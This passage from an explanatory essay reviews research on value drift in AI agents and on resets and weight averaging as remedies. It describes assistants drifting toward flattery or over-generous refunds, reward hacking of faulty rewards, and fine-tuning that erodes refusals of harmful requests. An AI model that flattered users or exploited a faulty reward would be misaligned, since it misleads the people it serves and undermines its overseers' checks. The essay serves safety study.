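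But Moltbook was only eight weeks old, and the Reddit forums were well established. When Lin and colleagues examined a human forum's first eight weeks, they found a correlation of 0.08, which was lower than Moltbook's but did differ significantly from chance. The average change in word use was 0.461, twice Moltbook's, which the researchers attribute to the forum's rapid growth. Comparing Moltbook with the human forum closest in age therefore provides little evidence that AI agents change in a distinctive way. Lin and colleagues also limit their conclusions to agents without persistent memory.

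In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on Moltbook itself, placing 13 OpenClaw agents there for a week. One had the default settings, and the others differed from it in their personality file, language model or operating rules. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment, while one with a talkative personality averaged 261 and one with a reserved personality averaged 9.

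These differences came from the initial settings, not drift. The researchers also prevented the agents from editing their personality files, and with only one agent per condition they could not measure how much identical agents would diverge. To study drift, Wilson and colleagues could run several copies of an agent with learning on and several with it off, and give them all the same values tests every week. If scores varied more among the learning copies than among the others, the extra variation would indicate idiosyncratic drift. A difference between the two groups' average scores would indicate common drift caused by learning.

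For a product such as ChatGPT, the equivalent is to keep some users on the old version. OpenAI did this before the April release, but it measured outcomes that flattery could improve. The comparison would have needed a separate test of honesty, and perhaps more time, since OpenAI attributed the problem partly to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

On a shared platform, copies that can't learn would still read posts written by agents that can. If those posts changed the copies' behavior, both groups would change together, and comparing them would understate the effect of learning. Measuring the full effect would require several separate platforms with learning agents and several without.

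## Trials of resets and averaging

Researchers have tested both resets and averaging, mostly on single models and often to improve a model's skills rather than preserve its values. Several of the results match the drift model. Others reveal one of its assumptions, that averaging two agents' weights also averages their behaviour.

### Restoring an agent's instructions but not its memory

*Layered Mutability*, by Krti Tallam, reports an experiment on resetting one layer of an agent but not another. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had an editable description of its own character. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. While working under the edited version, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which of these interactions to remember. Tallam then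 restored the original description but kept the memories.

A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous problems, such as whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete data.

| Condition | Description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
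| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The score for decisive style had risen by 5.0 points, and 3.4 points of that rise (68%) remained after the reset. The share varied by measure, from about 65% of the increase in the tendency to act at once to 94% of the loss in thoroughness.

The memories made no difference to the decisive-style score while the edited description was active, but they preserved most of the style once the description changed back. An operator who tested the agent before that change could have wrongly concluded that the memories were harmless.

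The experiment used one model family, five tasks and one judge. It had no control agent that kept the original description throughout and collected the same memories. Such an agent might have become just as decisive, because its users rewarded speed. So the result shows that a style stored in memory can persist after a reset, but not that the edited description was needed for the style to enter memory. The experiment also included only one reset, so it could not test the prediction that drift in a neglected layer keeps growing from one reset to the next.

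Tallam then ran a pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no judge. The pilot measured how far each answer's embedding was from that of the control answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the reverted agents' answers were on average 78% as far from the control as those of agents with both the edit and the memory. For Claude, the figure was 80%. But this time the memory consisted of 50 generic technical questions and answers, with no lesson about being decisive. Adding almost any text to a prompt can change the wording of an answer, and the distance doesn't show how the answer changed, so these answers may not have been more decisive than the control. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect of memory from general sensitivity to context.

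Clearing the memory as well would necessarily have restored the baseline. The model's weights were fixed and it retained nothing between calls, so its answers depended only on the text it received. With the original description and an empty memory, the agent would have received the same text as the control agent, and any remaining difference between their answers would have been due to chance.

This reasoning fails if the weights have changed, because the same text goes into a different model. The operator must then also restore the saved weights, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o.

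### Returning a model towards its original weights

Developers have used weight resets to limit a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns more reward but loses other abilities. The usual protection is to penalise the model for differing from a fixed reference, normally its original version. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, proposed periodic partial resets instead of relying on a strong penalty:

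1. Save the original weights and start a moving average from them.
2. Train the model. After each step, set the average to η times its old value plus 1 − η times the current weights, where η is slightly below 1.
3. After a fixed number of steps, replace the model's weights with the average.
4. Return the average to the original weights and go back to step 2.

The average lies between the original model and the current one, so step 3 keeps some of what the model has learned. Step 4 prevents the average from moving further from the original model with every cycle.

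The researchers first tested this on two linked translation models, one from French to English and the other from English to German. The training data paired French with German, so it did not require the English in the middle to stay correct. The results below are scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, averaged over five runs.

| Method | French to German | French to English |
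|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset achieved almost all of the gain in German with no loss of English compared with the frozen model. After the first reset, the German score recovered within 5,000 steps, but the English did not become as poor as it had been before the reset. This suggests that the model learned the useful skill faster than the damage built up, so it could recover the skill before much of the damage returned. An operator can't count on this difference in speed, because ratings that favour refunds might teach an assistant to be too generous as quickly as they teach it anything useful.

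In a larger test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the Llama-7B model to answer technical questions. Standard training reduced the share of programming problems the model solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset, the share stayed at 11.0% and reward rose slightly more than with standard training. The researchers caution that the method is sensitive to how often the resets occur, and they chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

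They also tried each reset separately on a task that rewarded positive film reviews. Resetting the model straight to its original weights worked better at high levels of reward, because the model drifted less. Resetting it to an average that was never itself reset to the original weights worked better at low levels, because the model lost less progress. Using both resets worked better than using either alone.

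The faster the average changes, the less of the original model it retains. After n updates, the original weights make up ηⁿ of the average. With η = 0.995, this is 61% after 100 updates but under 1% after 1,000. The resets were more than 20,000 training steps apart, so an average updated at every step would have retained almost nothing of the original, and step 4 would have made no difference. Step 4 did make a difference, so the average probably changed more slowly than the description implies. An operator who copies the method should check ηⁿ, because a fast average acts like a rolling backup and lets a trend continue.

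### Moving the reference to the model

In many newer training methods, a "reference reset" does the opposite, moving the reference to the model and leaving the model unchanged. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) penalised a small reasoning model for departing from a reference, but found that the penalty increasingly dominated training and slowed learning. NVIDIA replaced the reference with a recent version of the model from time to time, usually when test scores fell or stopped improving. Scores were falling at the end of the first training run, but improved again after such a replacement with otherwise unchanged settings. NVIDIA also cleared the optimiser's record of recent updates each time, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement.

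Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* how a fixed reference can stall training. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training at first makes that answer exponentially rarer, even though the average reward rises. The model then gives the answer too rarely to learn from it. A penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement is too weak to prevent this. With a strong penalty and a reference that moves regularly, each stage of training changes the model only slightly, but together the stages can reach the highest possible reward.

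This is an advantage only if the reward is right. Suppose a faulty reward gives a flattering answer Δ more points than an honest one, and the penalty has strength β. If each round of training continues to its optimum and the reference then moves to the new model, the odds of flattery after i rounds are

original odds × exp(iΔ/β)

With a fixed reference, the exponent stays at Δ/β however long training continues. If flattery starts at 1% and Δ equals β, a fixed reference limits it to 2.7%, but with a moving reference it reaches 60% after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) express this result as a weakening penalty. With a moving reference, the optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/i towards the original model,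 so protection against a trend is lost as the rounds continue.

Real training doesn't always reach these optima, and Ackermann and colleagues found that moving the reference can even reduce the exploitation of a faulty reward. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate, more trusted reward model to judge the results. The smallest Pythia model's summaries beat the comparison summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with a moving one. Two other models also improved, and the fourth scored about the same. Weakening the penalty while keeping the reference fixed did not produce the same benefit.

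They attribute this to long training between moves, which brings the model to weights where small changes barely affect the reward. The reward model tended to be more accurate there. But on a second task, the fixed reference gave better results for two of three model sizes. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can be stable under small changes and still be wrong. Customers' preference for refunds might be an example, since they would probably like a refund however the assistant worded it.

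Evidence from related methods is mixed. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the reference model was updated during training on a fixed set of preferences, models still performed well even far from the original reference. But when Ackermann and colleagues applied one version of this method to the Reddit summaries, its win rates were within two percentage points of the standard method's for all four models.

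*ARMOR* (2026) found that models reached higher performance when their reference moved every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it never moved. It also compared a reference saved at a model's peak with one saved after performance had declined. Training with either one improved the model, but the final result was markedly better with the one saved at the peak.

These methods aim to improve performance, so a moving reference is a reasonable choice. A developer who uses these methods can still keep the release version and regularly compare the new model's values with it. Without that comparison, the model could pass every check against its latest reference while drifting steadily away from the release version.

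### Averaging separate training runs

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined averaging with partial resets. Each cycle has three stages:

1. Several copies of a model train separately on the same reward. A penalty keeps each copy close to a moving average of its own weights.
2. The developer expresses each copy as a change from the starting weights, then merges these changes by spherical interpolation, which averages their directions without shortening them as a simple average would.
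3. The developer moves the merged model part of the way back towards the starting weights and uses the result to start the next cycle.

In tests on Google's Gemma 7B, this process gave more reward for a given distance from the original model. It takes a lot of compute because every cycle needs several reinforcement learning runs.

As the drift model predicts, merging cancels much of the change caused by the random examples in each copy's own run, but keeps the changes the copies have in common. These copies were trained with the same reward and set of prompts, so if the reward scores flattery too highly, the merged model will flatter too.

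Spherical interpolation can enlarge a shared fault. If two changes have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.25, their simple average is 79% as long as either, because the parts they don't share partly cancel. Spherical interpolation restores the full length, which makes the shared part about a quarter larger than in either copy.

The partial reset in stage 3 returns the model towards the start of the current cycle, not towards the original model. Suppose a trend adds 2.5 refunds in each cycle and stage 3 removes half of the cycle's change. The next three cycles then start 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 refunds above the level at release, and later cycles start higher still. If stage 3 instead moved the model halfway back to its release version, no cycle would start more than 2.5 refunds above that level. Ramé and colleagues see continued movement as a benefit because they want the model to keep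 improving. After the last cycle, their method also lets a developer choose any mixture of the final and original models, which is a partial reset towards a fixed reference.

### Averaging with the original model

Developers use "merging" to mean both averaging a model with its peers and averaging it with its original version. Only the second, which is a partial reset, reduces a shared trend.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used this kind of partial reset to restore refusals. They trained safety-tuned models on harmless tasks, then set the weights to

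merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

Merging moves the model a fraction 1 − λ of the way back to its starting point. In the clearest case, training Llama-3 on medical conversations raised its compliance with one set of harmful requests from 0% to 30.06%. Merging reduced that compliance to 0.32% and slightly improved the quality of the model's medical answers.

This is better than if compliance were proportional to distance from the original weights. In that case, 3% compliance would have remained even at λ = 0.1, the smallest value Farn and colleagues tried. Refusals evidently returned well before the model lost its medical skill.

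The result depended on the merging method, however. On another set of harmful requests, fine-tuning had raised compliance from 1% to 39%. The simple average reduced it to 4%, but two more elaborate merging methods left it at 23% and 24%. The researchers chose the λ for each method that performed best on the medical task, which does not ensure that the resulting mixture is also safe.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve more of what a model had learned by correcting only some of its layers. They trained a separate safe model on harmful requests paired with safe responses. For each layer, they used the difference between the safety-tuned model and its version before safety tuning to identify directions associated with safety. They merged a fine-tuned layer with the same layer of the safe model only if its change was poorly aligned with these directions.

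The table shows results for four models trained on school mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe, followed by accuracy in mathematics.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole model merged with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
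| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

Merging the whole model with the original acted as a partial reset in three of the four models, leaving the unsafe share between its original and fine-tuned levels. Merging also undid some useful learning, including half of Qwen-2.5's improvement in mathematics.

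SafeMERGE left three models safer than they were before fine-tuning. A return towards the original models would not be expected to do that, so the improvement probably comes from the extra safety training of the model they were merged with. SafeMERGE is therefore better understood as a new push in a safer direction than as a reset. Such a push can correct faults already present at release, but only if someone has identified the fault and trained a model without it.

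The results depended strongly on how layers were chosen. When Djuhera and colleagues selected Llama-3.1's layers by the size of their change instead of its direction, accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1% and 17.4% of responses were still unsafe. Large changes can be useful, so an operator who resets the layers that changed most may remove skills while leaving the drift in place.

Both studies corrected a model once, after a single course of training. The drift model predicts that refusals would weaken again if the company resumed the training that had weakened them.

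### When averaged weights do not give averaged behaviour

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, report a case in which one behaviour survived merging and another almost vanished. They trained one copy of a small Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests disguised to evade safeguards. They then merged the two copies using four standard methods, giving each copy equal weight.

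| Model | Correct harm ratings (%) | Disguised requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to rate | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 |
| Average of the two scores | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Merged models | 0.6–12.9 | 81.1–85.3 |

Training changed the two copies in almost unrelated directions (cosine 0.011), not opposite ones, but the refusal copy's changes were four to five times as large in each layer. If two unrelated changes differ in length by a factor of 4.5, their average has a cosine of 0.98 with the larger and 0.22 with the smaller. The refusal copy therefore had much more influence on the result, even though the two copies were averaged equally.

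The refusal copy had trained on about 29 times as many examples, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data. Three of the methods still gave at most 10.5% correct ratings. The fourth gave 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Unequal data therefore did not fully explain the results, although the new refusal copy was already weaker at refusing before merging.

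Merging may have removed the models' tendency to give ratings more than their ability to recognise harm, which could explain the loss of correct ratings. The base model scored only 0.3%, whereas guessing among four levels should score about 25%, so it apparently seldom gave a valid rating. The experiment also used just one small model and one pair of tasks.

In a fleet, the same mechanism would give the most influence to the agents whose weights had changed most, which might be the busiest agents or the ones with the most unusual customers. Choudhary and colleagues also cite earlier work in which merging one misaligned model with aligned ones made the merged model less safe. An operator could limit the size of each agent's change before averaging, but that would not reduce a change that all the agents shared.

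Averaging the assistants' weights need not average their behaviour, even when the changes are equally large, because behaviour is rarely proportional to the weights. Suppose half the assistants in a fleet grant 10% of doubtful refund requests and the other half grant 30%. If averaging their weights averages the log-odds of a refund, every assistant will then grant 17.9%, down from a fleet mean of 20%. If the two halves instead granted 1% and 60%, the mean would fall from 30.5% to 11%. Averaging can therefore move the population mean by itself, and the error grows with the spread between assistants.

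Weight averaging also depends on the models having a common origin. *WARP* relies on the observation that the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can often be linearly interpolated without a loss of performance. Because this holds often but not always, an operator should test a merged agent as a new agent, even if every agent merged into it has passed the same tests.

### Testing both remedies on one fleet

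None of these trials compared resets with re-aggregation on a fleet whose trend and idiosyncratic drift were known in advance. *WARP* comes closest because it uses both remedies, but its main measures were reward and distance from the starting model. Neither shows how far the copies' values differed or whether a shared fault survived merging.

A researcher could create both kinds of drift. Every assistant would train on ratings that favour refunds by a fixed amount, which produces a trend. Each would serve its own random sequence of customers, which makes the assistants differ. Some fleets would return to their release weights every 25 steps, some would average their weights, some would do both, and some would do neither. The researcher would test every assistant just before and just after each intervention, to separate its effect from the drift that follows.

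A trial with only one fleet for each remedy would give weak evidence. With the drift rates from the earlier example, the mean at step 100 should be about 2.5 refunds above its value at release in a fleet that resets and about 10 above in a fleet that averages. Chance would make this difference of 7.5 refunds uncertain by about 3.5. With four fleets for each remedy, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.8, and the difference would be clear.
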